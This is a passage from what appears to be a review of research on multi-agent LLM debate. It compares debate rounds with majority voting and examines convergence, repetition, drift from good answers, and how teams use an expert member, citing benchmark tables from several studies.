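| Medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| Commonsense | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| Choosing the better text | 47.7 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 45.6 |

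Four of the benchmarks fit the description, but formal logic doesn't, since its accuracy fell by nine points between the first round and the fifth. On arithmetic and the word problems, most of the fall had happened by round two, so accuracy looks flat from then on. The published curves begin after round one, when the average agent had already lost 27 points on arithmetic compared with an agent working alone.

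In a more direct test, Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point and compared average accuracy before and after. In six comparisons on formal logic, three for each model, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points. This supports the theory, but the test used the ring layout, where the theorem doesn't necessarily apply. The nine-point fall on the same benchmark happened in the fully connected layout, where the theorem should apply.

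The arithmetic result is also odd because many of the wrong answers must have been scattered even after two rounds. The average agent was right 48.8% of the time, but the vote was right 76% of the time. If the agents had talked one another into the same wrong answers, the vote would have scored about as low as the average agent. On medicine, the two scores were nearly equal (80.2% and 80.5%), as you'd expect if the agents had converged.

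Scattered errors are more likely to come from slips or unreadable replies than from persuasion. Choi and colleagues limited each reply to 512 tokens, and a reply cut off before giving its answer would probably count as wrong. Their results don't establish whether this happened, which matters because much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic.

### Keeping the right answers in place

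If discussion corrects wrong answers about as often as it spoils right ones, the obvious improvement is to protect the right ones. Choi and colleagues tested this idea with an "oracle", a program with access to the correct answers. Once an agent answers correctly, the program fixes that agent's answer for the rest of the debate. Agents with wrong answers can still change theirs.

After five rounds in the fully connected layout, the oracle raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the 76.9% for voting. On formal logic, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. The paper's two tables give slightly different scores for ordinary debate on formal logic, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps. The oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the correct answer. It also keeps lucky guesses as well as sound corrections, and every extra round gives the agents another chance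 to guess right. So 82.9% is a generous estimate of what better debate could achieve.

Choi and colleagues also tried two versions that use the majority answer as a stand-in for the truth. In the first, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority keeps its answer. In the second, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise writes a new one. These versions raised the five-round average from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8% respectively, and both reached about 76.3% in two-round debates. That recovers most of the accuracy that debate had lost, but the average is still no higher than the vote's. Both versions limit how far discussion can move the group from its first majority, so it makes sense that their results are close to the vote's.

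### More rounds or more agents

Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of agents separately, using Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. When three agents talked for one to ten rounds before voting, accuracy tended to fall slightly as rounds were added, apart from a sudden rise at round ten. When the researchers fixed the debate at three rounds and varied the group from one agent to ten, accuracy tended to rise slightly with more agents.

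The jump at round ten suggested that a late round might improve a debate's outcome, so Kaesberg and colleagues added a step in which agents could challenge and replace the group's final answer. This step did not improve results on any of four benchmarks, and it made about 3% of answers worse on the two reasoning benchmarks, StrategyQA and a reading-comprehension test. The jump at round ten may just be noise.

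*L-MAD* reports a similar result for Japanese civil law. Groups of two to five Qwen3-8B agents were given a statute and a statement, and had to decide whether the statement followed from the statute. Accuracy rose modestly with more agents but fell as the number of rounds increased from one to five.

In one of the failures, a single bad objection undid a correct decision. The agents had to judge whether a pledgee of real estate, someone who holds it as security for a debt, pays the management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three correctly answered yes in the first round. In the second, one objected that the article doesn't contain the words about the contract, the other two agreed, and the group changed its answer to no. The researchers blame instructions that tell agents to criticise earlier answers, because in a long discussion these encourage agents to invent doubts.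 In Choi and colleagues' model, reading three matching answers can only strengthen an agent's belief in that answer, but these agents were responding to a bad argument.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, varied rounds on two sets of mathematics problems, one in text and one with images. Accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, and on the text problems it declined slightly after the first few rounds. They conclude that adding agents works better, but their numbers are uneven:

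| Agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text problems, % correct | 53.4 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Image problems, % correct | 66.6 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

With 500 questions per benchmark, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The upward trend is plausible but weak.

The same study has evidence in favour of short debates. On text questions, three agents debating for two rounds averaged 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than a vote over five independent answers for four of five models, and 0.2 points lower for the fifth. Choi and colleagues had used two of the same models, but here each reply could run to 4,096 tokens, and the gaps were far smaller than the 23-point gap in arithmetic. On the text mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.4% with the vote and 78.6% with debate. The questions and other settings also differed, so the longer limit may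 not explain the smaller gap.

Li and colleagues read 100 failed debates. In 65 of them, agents reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, an agent gave the right answer, but it was not selected as the final answer. More rounds would not obviously fix the first problem, because agents that share a mistake have no one to correct it.

*MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how to select among agents' answers. Several agents propose answers, a central agent picks one, and the others see the choice before the next round. Going from two agents to four raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 86.9% to 90.4%, and on harder competition problems from 25.3% to 30.5%. Beyond four agents, accuracy levelled off and then declined slightly. The best results came with three or four agents and two or three rounds.

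Yang and colleagues explain this pattern by separating the chance that at least one proposal is right from the chance that the central agent then picks a right one. Adding agents mainly raises the chance of having a right proposal. A second or third round can improve the central agent's choice by focusing attention on good evidence, but further rounds make the proposals more alike and spread early errors.

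Yang and colleagues' system also suggests a likely explanation for the poor centralised scores in Choi and colleagues' study, where the central agent wrote a new answer each round. When Yang and colleagues had their central agent write an answer instead of choosing one, accuracy dropped substantially, even though the proposals included the right answer about as often in both cases. They suspect that writing from a long and noisy set of proposals blurs the differences between them.

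These results fit how voting works, since an extra agent adds a new first answer, while an extra round has the same agents revise answers they've already seen. Kaesberg and colleagues found more support for this when they changed how their agents interact. Normally, the first agent proposed an answer and the others tended to refine it. Requiring every agent to draft its own answer first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. Under the voting rules, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when agents could see only the previous turn's solutions and couldn't otherwise communicate.

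### The value of the first exchange

Some debate can still be better than none. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), agents turned written problems into mathematical optimisation models. The researchers tried zero to three rounds of debate on four benchmarks, and most of the improvement came in the first round. Improvement lasted longer in *When Order Matters* (2026), where three agents debated by speaking in sequence. On 50 difficult science questions, most of the gain came between rounds one and four, after which accuracy and agreement both levelled off.

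Ferreira and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown. They ran more than 5,500 debates and control runs with 23 open-weight models, and varied the number of rounds for ten teams of three different models. They count the separate first answers as round one, so their five rounds contain four exchanges. The first column below is a vote before any discussion:

| Benchmark, % correct | First answers | 1 exchange | 2 exchanges | 3 exchanges | 4 exchanges |
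|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.5 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Word problems | 91.7 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Academic questions | 74.1 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| Commonsense | 79.2 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| Average | 84.6 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |

The first exchange raised scores by 2.6 points on average, and the next three lowered them by a total of 0.2 points. On commonsense questions, teams scored below their starting point after the fourth exchange. Teams of only weak models gained the most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but then lost some of that gain.

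These results contradict Choi and colleagues' finding that a vote on the first answers does better than debate. The team's size may be part of the reason. Three agents can easily give three different answers, which leaves a vote with no majority, and reading one another's work can help them reach one. The teams also combined models with different strengths, so each agent had more to learn from the others than from copies of itself.

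The agents in this study did not behave like a martingale either. They changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their initial wrong majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. The agents seem to have recognised good answers more often than chance, at least at first.

The first exchange doubles the number of replies from three to six, though, and a team could use the extra replies as first answers in a larger vote. An exchange that improves on a small vote may not improve on a larger one. Ferreira and colleagues compared three rounds among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers from the same models. For 80 mixed teams, the vote scored 89.4% and the debate 88.4%. For teams of identical models, the vote and the debate were level on three of the four benchmarks above, and the vote was ahead by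 2.3 points on commonsense questions.

A technical limit also made debate look worse than it was. Five of the models produced such long reasoning that the transcript filled the context window, and the agents returned empty answers in the last round, which the scoring software marked as wrong. For teams of identical models, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points. After the researchers enlarged the window and repeated the affected runs, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

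A different limit had the opposite effect on a set of very hard science questions. Some models had too few tokens to finish reasoning on their own, while debating agents could use their peers' answers. This gave debate an apparent lead of 3.2 points, which disappeared when every model had the full token allowance. Studies that report harm from long debates should state how many replies were empty or cut short.

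### Replies to the martingale argument

Designers of new debate systems have been trying to get around the martingale result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues titled a 2026 paper *Breaking the Martingale Curse*. Most of these designs accept the mathematics but change the conditions it assumes, usually by giving some answers more influence than others.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes weighting each answer by the agent's confidence. Suppose the earlier agent with counts (3, 2) reads five answers, three of which are right. If confident agents are more often right, the right answers might add 1.2 each and the wrong ones 0.8. The agent's belief then becomes 6.6/10.2, or about 0.65, compared with 0.6 under equal weights. Over many rounds, belief rises on average. But if agents are just as confident when they're wrong, the advantage disappears. The paper also proposes starting with more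 varied answers, which improves the initial chance of success, though later rounds still don't raise or lower belief on average.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) offers another reply, but it changes who decides. One leader controls the answer while the other agents offer criticism, so their beliefs no longer blend symmetrically. The proof of improvement needs further assumptions, and Choi and colleagues' poor results with a centralised layout suggest that a central agent doesn't guarantee better decisions. Tian and colleagues' memory masking also treats answers unequally, by hiding some messages from agents.

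The reply that best matches the experiments is *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which combines two opposing effects. If agents can tell good criticism from bad, their beliefs improve with each round, but the total improvement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from four rounds to eight then adds about as much as going from two to four. The agents also read increasingly similar material and their answers become more alike, so five agents count as fewer than five independent voters. Better beliefs can outweigh this loss of independence in early rounds, but the loss can outweigh the improvement later, which would produce the early peak and slow decline that several of these studies found.

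*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem doesn't apply to open-ended writing, because there is no fixed list of answers to count and quality varies continuously. Choi and colleagues think their model could extend to such tasks by grouping similar texts. They tested debate on summaries of 30 news articles and found little change over three rounds, but 30 articles are too few to settle the matter. If the theorem doesn't apply, debate could help with open-ended writing, but it wouldn't follow that it does.

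Most of these experiments used models much weaker than today's best. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because frontier models already answer nearly all standard benchmark questions correctly, which leaves little for a debate to improve. Debate research has begun to use newer models, including GPT-5.6 in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026). A model that judges arguments better should gain more from reading them, but it also starts with more correct answers, so a debate has fewer mistakes to fix and could change more right answers to wrong ones.

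## What long transcripts contain: repetition, convergence and drift from the question

As a discussion goes on, agents tend to write longer messages with less new material. *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu et al., 2024) measured this by making groups of three agents talk for ten rounds, even if they agreed much earlier. In each round, every agent sent a message, could propose a solution, and then voted on the latest proposals. All the agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

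The groups worked on two tasks. In one, they divided three goods, and each agent valued a different good most. The score was the agents' combined satisfaction as a share of the maximum possible. In the other, they predicted how a particular person would rate a movie. One agent had basic facts about the person and the movie, another had the person's past ratings, and the third had other people's ratings of the movie.

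### Longer messages with less in them

The average message grew from 43 words to 92 in the trading task and from 67 to 105 in the movie task. Cho and colleagues report 84% growth, which is the average of the two tasks' increases. Most of the growth happened by round three, when messages had reached 82 and 95 words.

To measure how much was new, the researchers converted each message into an embedding. They averaged the embeddings of the previous round to find its centre, and then calculated

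information distance = 1 − (cosine similarity between the new message and that centre),

averaged over the messages in the round. The distance fell from 0.28 in round two to about 0.10 in round ten of the trading task, and from 0.20 to 0.09 in the movie task. A distance of 0.10 is a similarity of 0.90, which is where the study's figure of 90% similarity to the previous round comes from.

That figure doesn't mean agents copied 90% of their words. Messages about the same topic have similar embeddings even when they add new content, and similarity was already 0.72 and 0.80 in round two. If an agent changes its predicted rating from 3 to 4, the embedding of its message may also barely change.

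Repetition did not reliably go with worse decisions. In the movie task, messages became about equally repetitive under all six voting rules that Cho and colleagues tried. Under majority voting, the average error rose from 0.81 rating points after the first round to 0.86 after the tenth, but when agents could spread points over several proposals, it fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Each figure covers only 100 predictions, so some of the change could be due to chance.

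Agents that carry out practical work also repeat themselves. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, and not recognising when to stop made up another 12.4%. Both figures are shares of the labelled failures, so they don't show what proportion of runs had a repeated step or how often repetition caused a team to fail its task.

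*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to both successful and failed runs of agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Repeating a step may simply be part of exploring a problem.

### Stopping when messages stop changing

Cho and colleagues used information distance to decide when to end a conversation. They found the round with the best result in each of a set of finished conversations, then averaged the information distance in those rounds. This average, about 0.18 for the trading task and 0.13 for the movie task, became the threshold. Software then ended each new conversation as soon as its distance dropped below the threshold, which happened after an average of 3.3 rounds in the trading task and 3.7 in the movie task.

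A second stopping rule used the type of each message, such as a proposal or a request for information. It checked for pairs of types in successive rounds that had correlated with performance in earlier conversations. It stopped only about a third of conversations, usually around round six or seven.

The study's main result is that stopping rules based on language made performance "13% closer to oracle" with half the rounds. The oracle ends every conversation at its best round, which can only be identified afterwards. The rules therefore closed 13% of the gap between always talking for ten rounds and the oracle, but did not raise the score itself by 13%. The figure of half the rounds seems to be an average of the two rules' stopping rounds that excludes all the conversations the second rule never stopped.

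Results also varied with the voting rule. In the movie task, the distance rule reduced the error from 0.86 to 0.78 under majority voting, but raised it from 0.76 to 0.81 when agents could spread their points. Averaged over the six voting rules, the error was 0.81 with the distance rule and 0.83 with all ten rounds.

A much simpler rule did almost as well as one based on measuring the language. It stopped every conversation after the same number of rounds, set by the average best round from earlier conversations. In the movie task this nearly always meant stopping after round one, and the average error was 0.82.

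When every decision in the trading task had to be unanimous, stopping early under the distance rule cut the score from 48% of the maximum to 39%, probably because it ended some conversations before the agents had agreed on any division of the goods. A group may repeat itself because it is stuck rather than finished, and a threshold on repetition stops the conversation in either case.

### Ten agents, fewer than ten judgments

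Repetition matters more if people treat the number of agents who agree as evidence. Suppose ten agents choose between two answers that seem equally likely at first, and each agent is right 60% of the time. If they answer independently and all choose the same one, each agent multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds after ten agents are

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1.

If nine of them copied the first, the odds are still 1.5 to 1. The final vote is ten to nothing either way.

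Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. When agents estimate a number, such as a movie rating, and their errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging n agents is as precise as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 10/3.7, or about 2.7. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The formula is only a rough guide for votes, but the same problem arises there.

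Copies of a model tend to make similar errors before they discuss anything, so discussion may explain only part of a group's final agreement. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of discussion from this existing similarity by pairing each group with a run in which the same agents worked alone.

Each group had 25 agents with personas such as a nurse, an accountant or a retiree. The researchers gave every agent an initial position on abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country. Positions ran from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), with 12 agents on each side and one in the middle. These questions have no agreed right answer, so convergence would not mean the agents were getting closer to the truth.

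The agents talked for ten rounds, reading their own previous message and those of their neighbours. In the solo run, each agent started from the same first message but from then on read only its own. A different model read every message and placed it on the scale. The spread of opinion is the variance,

variance = average of (agent's position − group's average position)²,

which is 0 if all the agents hold the same position and close to 1 if they split evenly between the two extremes. The average results for three small open-weight models were:

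| Condition | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Ring with a few shortcuts, about 6 neighbours each | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two loosely linked blocks, about 7 neighbours each | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with less variety than the same agents did alone. But the solo agents still lost 44% of their variety, and without the solo runs, that loss would have looked like an effect of discussion. Almost all of the solo loss happened between the first and second rounds. The prompts may be partly responsible, because only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their position.

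The groups began evenly balanced, but in 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one. In 21 of those runs, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. Averaging everyone's views would have left the groups near neutral.

By the second round, the first in which agents read what the others had written, groups had already lost 62% to 69% of the variety they would lose in total. Fadel and colleagues therefore recommend collecting judgments before any discussion and treating later messages as arguments, not as extra votes.

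They also tried to slow the convergence. Their most effective method, Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate, changes what an agent reads and when it can change its mind:

- Software removes names, merges near-identical messages and sorts the rest by side. It adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason to agree. When one side has almost vanished, the software brings back recent messages from that side.
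- The agent answers twice, with a different side's arguments first each time. Its position changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then by the smaller of the two moves.
- An agent that takes a side and hasn't moved for two rounds reads an argument for the opposite side and answers again.

Suppose an agent slightly in favour (+0.33) moves to +1 when it reads the supporting arguments first and to +0.67 when it reads the opposing ones first. Its new position is +0.67. If either order leaves its position unchanged, it stays at +0.33.

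With this method, the average variance after ten rounds was 0.226, twice the 0.113 for ordinary discussion. Only 5 runs ended with everyone on one side, compared with 53 in ordinary discussion. Opinions still converged, but the variance took about one round longer to fall to half its starting value. The model that measured opinions was also part of the method, so the improvement may be partly an artefact.

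Slower convergence is not always desirable. If a question has a right answer, an agent that won't change its answer may be ignoring a good correction. Fadel and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the arguments, and they acknowledge that their methods may just make agents less responsive.

### Drifting away from a good answer

Tasks with a reference solution make it easier to judge whether later rounds damage an answer. Becker and colleagues had three agents with expert personas discuss problems from ten benchmarks for exactly seven turns. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two turns, so most of the transcript comes after a normal discussion could have ended.

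The researchers add up the changes in score from round to round, which gives the last score minus the first. The table shows this difference for six of the benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 70B and voting. It also shows the share of debates that drifted at any point, and the share of those that recovered.

| Task, % of debates | Better at turn 7 than turn 1 | Worse at turn 7 than turn 1 | Drifted at some point | Recovered, of those that drifted |
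|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.2 | 69.9 | 76.3 | 8.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 26.5 | 69.5 | 88.6 | 19.8 |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 54.1 | 74.6 | 19.0 |
| Following detailed instructions | 6.1 | 11.8 | 20.8 | 44.7 |
| Algebra problems | 3.8 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 39.1 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 3.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 18.5 |

More debates got worse than better on all ten benchmarks. But the very high rates of drift for writing tasks are less alarming than they look, because Becker and colleagues scored the texts with BERTScore and counted any drop, however small, as drift. If every revision were equally likely to raise or lower the score, six revisions would include at least one drop 98% of the time.

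The comparison between the first and last turns is more convincing. Random rewording should improve about as many texts as it spoils, but five times as many translations got worse as improved. However, a translation can move away from the reference text and still be good. On multiple-choice questions, where a decline means a right answer became wrong, the difference was usually one to three percentage points and at most 4.7.

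Eight people then read excerpts from 170 debates that had drifted and marked what was wrong. They could mark several problems in the same excerpt. The most common problem was a lack of progress, in 60 excerpts, followed by poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity, which includes overanalysis, in 43. Only 35 excerpts, about a fifth, contained agents going off topic or not following the instructions. Agents straying from the task also made up a modest 7.4% of failures in Cemri and colleagues' data.

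"Problem drift" often describes agents tinkering with an answer while still on the subject. Becker and colleagues point out that repetition can't lower a score unless the answer changes. They suggest that agents with nothing left to add propose small changes that make the answer worse. This is plausible, but the reviewers saw no debates in which the score held steady, and those may have contained just as much repetition. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has the same limitation because it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

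Becker and colleagues tested two ways to repair drift in debates on academic questions. They first used the correct answers to identify any turn in which the answer got worse. In one repair, a fourth agent reads that turn and advises the others. In the other, the agents rewrite the turn. Of 373 debates, 49 drifted without repair, 40 with advice and 36 with rewriting. The 31% reduction they report for advice applies to weaker agents. Rewriting had a built-in advantage, because a second try after a known mistake often helps.

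In real use there is no answer key, so a judge model has to spot the bad turns by comparing successive answers. The judge caught 57% of them, but only 15% of the turns it flagged were bad. Even so, combining the judge with rewriting reduced the accuracy lost over seven turns from 4.65 points to 2.59. With the smaller Qwen2-7B, combining the judge with advice reduced the loss from 3.66 points to 0.08.

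These debates were still no more accurate at the end than after one turn, and they took far more computation. Becker and colleagues object that stopping after one turn would sacrifice the gains in the 4% to 38% of debates that later improve. But a system could keep those gains and avoid the more numerous declines only if it could identify which debates to continue, and a judge that raises so many false alarms can't do that.

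### Harder questions take longer

Groups that can stop when they agree will usually spend longer on harder questions, so a difference in accuracy between long and short discussions doesn't by itself show that the extra length caused it. If a group gets 90% of easy questions right in one round and 50% of hard ones right in five, its long discussions will be much less accurate than its short ones, even if talking never changes an answer.

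Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, found signs of this in discussions that ended by consensus. To gauge difficulty, he gave the same questions to a single model. On questions that took the groups four or more turns, the single model's score was usually lower too. The table shows both scores on three of the six tasks:

| Task | Who answered | 1 turn | 2–3 turns | 4 or more turns |
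|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Single model | 51.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| | Group | 45.1 | 49.7 | 45.4 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Single model | 57.8 | 56.9 | 44.6 |
| | Group | 62.2 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| Ethical questions | Single model | 82.9 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| | Group | 93.5 | 86.5 | 47.1 |

In reading comprehension, the groups scored 4.3 points lower in the longest discussions than in those of two or three turns. This drop alone doesn't show that talking too long did harm, because the single model dropped by 11.3 points on the same questions. The groups handled these harder questions relatively well.

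On the other two tasks, long discussions seem to go with opposite results. Groups did much better than the single model in multi-step reasoning, but their performance collapsed on ethical questions, which Becker calls "alignment collapse". Comparing groups with a single model can't fully correct for difficulty. A discussion continues when agents reject the current draft, so the long ones may be those that started with a bad draft or a confusing question. Most discussions ended within three turns, so the last column covers relatively few questions.

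Both patterns largely disappear when every debate has the same length. In Becker and colleagues' seven-turn debates, 5.8% got worse on multi-step reasoning and 3.7% got better. On ethical questions, 8.2% got worse and 5.7% got better, a much smaller change than the 46-point gap between short and long discussions in the earlier study. The two studies used different ethical questions and decision methods, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the apparent effect of length came from which discussions ran long.

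If researchers set the number of rounds in advance, harder questions don't get longer discussions, and the same group's answers to the same question can be compared after each round. A fair test also needs solo runs and questions with known answers. The study by Cho and colleagues and the seven-turn debates both had set lengths and reference answers but no solo runs, while Fadel and colleagues included solo runs but used questions with no right answers.

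Fixing the length of a discussion makes agents continue even after they have agreed. That is a fair test of a system that doesn't stop when its agents agree, but researchers can learn little from it about a group that is still arguing after two rounds. To find out whether such a group should continue, a researcher could end a random half of the unresolved discussions with a vote and let the others go on.

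## Teams with one expert: how other members' opinions weaken the best answer

When one agent knows more than its teammates, the team can match that agent by adopting its answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams manage this. They define strong synergy as a team doing at least as well as its best member, and weak synergy as a team doing at least as well as its members' average.

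Each team had four agents and no leader or assigned roles. Each agent answered alone and then told the others its answer. The agents then held four rounds of discussion, even if they agreed sooner. They spoke in random order and read the whole transcript. Each then gave a final answer separately, and the majority answer became the team's, with ties broken at random.

### Ranking survival gear

Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. Lost at Sea is a similar task about a yacht fire. In Student Body President, the agents rank four candidates, and the facts they all know favour the wrong one.

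The score is the team's total error, which is the sum of the distances between each item's position in the team's ranking and its correct position. An item that belongs in first place but ends up third adds 2. A random ranking of 15 items has an average error of about 75.

To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent all the specialist information, such as NASA's reasoning about each item. Each team had four agents, either all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. In one condition, the team didn't know who the expert was. In another, the researchers named the expert and told everyone to adopt its complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid compromising. The expert also answered alone.

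The relative synergy gap expresses the team's shortfall as a share of the expert's score:

relative synergy gap = (team's error − expert's error) / expert's error.

For tests scored by accuracy, the numerator is the expert's accuracy minus the team's. Either way, zero means that the team matched the expert. These are the results when one agent had all the information:

| Task | Error, expert alone | Error, expert named | Error, expert unnamed | Relative gap, named | Relative gap, unnamed |
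|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 14.8 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 82% | 79% |
| Lost at Sea | 20.0 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 59% | 56% |
| Student Body President | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 74% | 99% |

(The percentages appear to average the gaps of separate runs, so they don't exactly match the average errors.)

Pappu and colleagues split a team's shortfall against its expert into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it is told who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far the team then still falls short of the expert working alone. On the moon task, the identification gap was −0.3 and the leveraging gap was 10.6, so naming the expert did not help. The two gaps were 1.2 and 10.6 on the sea task, and 1.6 and 2.0 on the election task.

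The added error came from the members without expert information, not from discussion itself. When all four agents had the information, the team's error was 16.2 on the moon task and 19.1 on the sea task, about the same as one expert alone. Replacing three of those experts with agents that lacked the information raised the errors to 25.4 and 30.6.

Stronger instructions did help. The researchers used a program called GEPA to search for a better message on the moon task, and the resulting message told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. The error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, which closed two-thirds of the gap to the expert's error of 13.6 in those runs. But agents have little left to discuss if they copy one member's answer.

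### Losses on five benchmarks

The other tests used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, with a different team for each. The models are listed from strongest to weakest:

- **MMLU Pro**, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects: GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku
- **GPQA Diamond**, graduate-level science: o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o
- **SimpleQA**, short factual questions: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4
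- **Humanity's Last Exam**, very hard specialist questions, text only: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5
- **MATH-500**, competition mathematics: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo

Here the expert for each question is an agent that got it right on its own, or the most accurate model overall if no agent did. A team that always followed this expert would reach the score in the last column, which counts the questions that at least one member got right.

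| Benchmark, % correct | Vote without discussion | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

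The study's headline result is a loss of between 6.3% and 41.1%. These figures compare the team that didn't know its expert with the last column. The other two columns below apply the same formula to other pairs of scores:

| Benchmark | Loss against "at least one correct", expert unnamed | The same, expert named | Loss against the best single model, expert unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
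| GPQA Diamond | 14.4% | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| SimpleQA | 18.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.1% | 24.2% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 20.3% | 5.1% | 14.3% |

According to the paper's conclusion, teams lose 6.3% to 41.1% even when told who the expert is, but the paper's results don't support that. When teams were told, the largest loss was 24.2%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Without that information, they fell well short of the best model on MATH-500 and slightly short on the other four benchmarks, where the gaps could easily be chance with 100 questions.

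Naming the expert also helps the team more than it seems to, because the researchers used the answer key to decide whom to name. Real teams have no answer key, so Pappu and colleagues consider the condition in which no expert is named closer to practice.

They conclude that teams have more trouble using their expert's knowledge than identifying the expert. This fits the two survival tasks but not most of the benchmarks. On SimpleQA, telling the team which agent was the expert recovered 9 of the 11.3 points between the score of a team that wasn't told and the upper bound. It recovered 12 of 16 points on MATH-500 and 7 of 12.8 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the message only identified which agent was the relative expert on the topic and didn't instruct the others to defer to it.

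On all five benchmarks, discussion also beat a vote on the first answers. It doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam, from 14% to 28%. Choi and colleagues based their case for voting on copies of one model, which start out about equally accurate. In a mixed team, three weaker models can outvote the strongest before seeing its reasons.

The researchers also tried letting agents stay silent in any round if they had nothing to add. When the team wasn't told which member was the expert, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 71% and lowered it on SimpleQA from 51% to 48%. Silence may help most when several members are weak, as on MATH-500, but one benchmark isn't enough to show that.

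### What averaging would do

Suppose the expert says 10, which is right, and every other member says 20. If a team of n agents averages its members' answers, it gets

(10 + 20(n − 1)) / n = 20 − 10/n.

If the expert answers 10, the other members each answer 20 and the team takes the average, a team of two answers 15, a team of four 17.5 and a team of eight 18.75. The expert's answer stays the same, but its weight in the average falls from a half to an eighth.

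Averaging hurts here because the other members all err in the same direction. If the three others in a team of four said 0, 10 and 20, the average would be right. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* with rough numerical estimates, such as quantities in physics or geography. Copies of one model tended to repeat the same mistake, so averaging reduced their error by only about 6%. A team of five different models had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for its best member. Less accurate members can therefore improve an estimate if their mistakes differ from the expert's.

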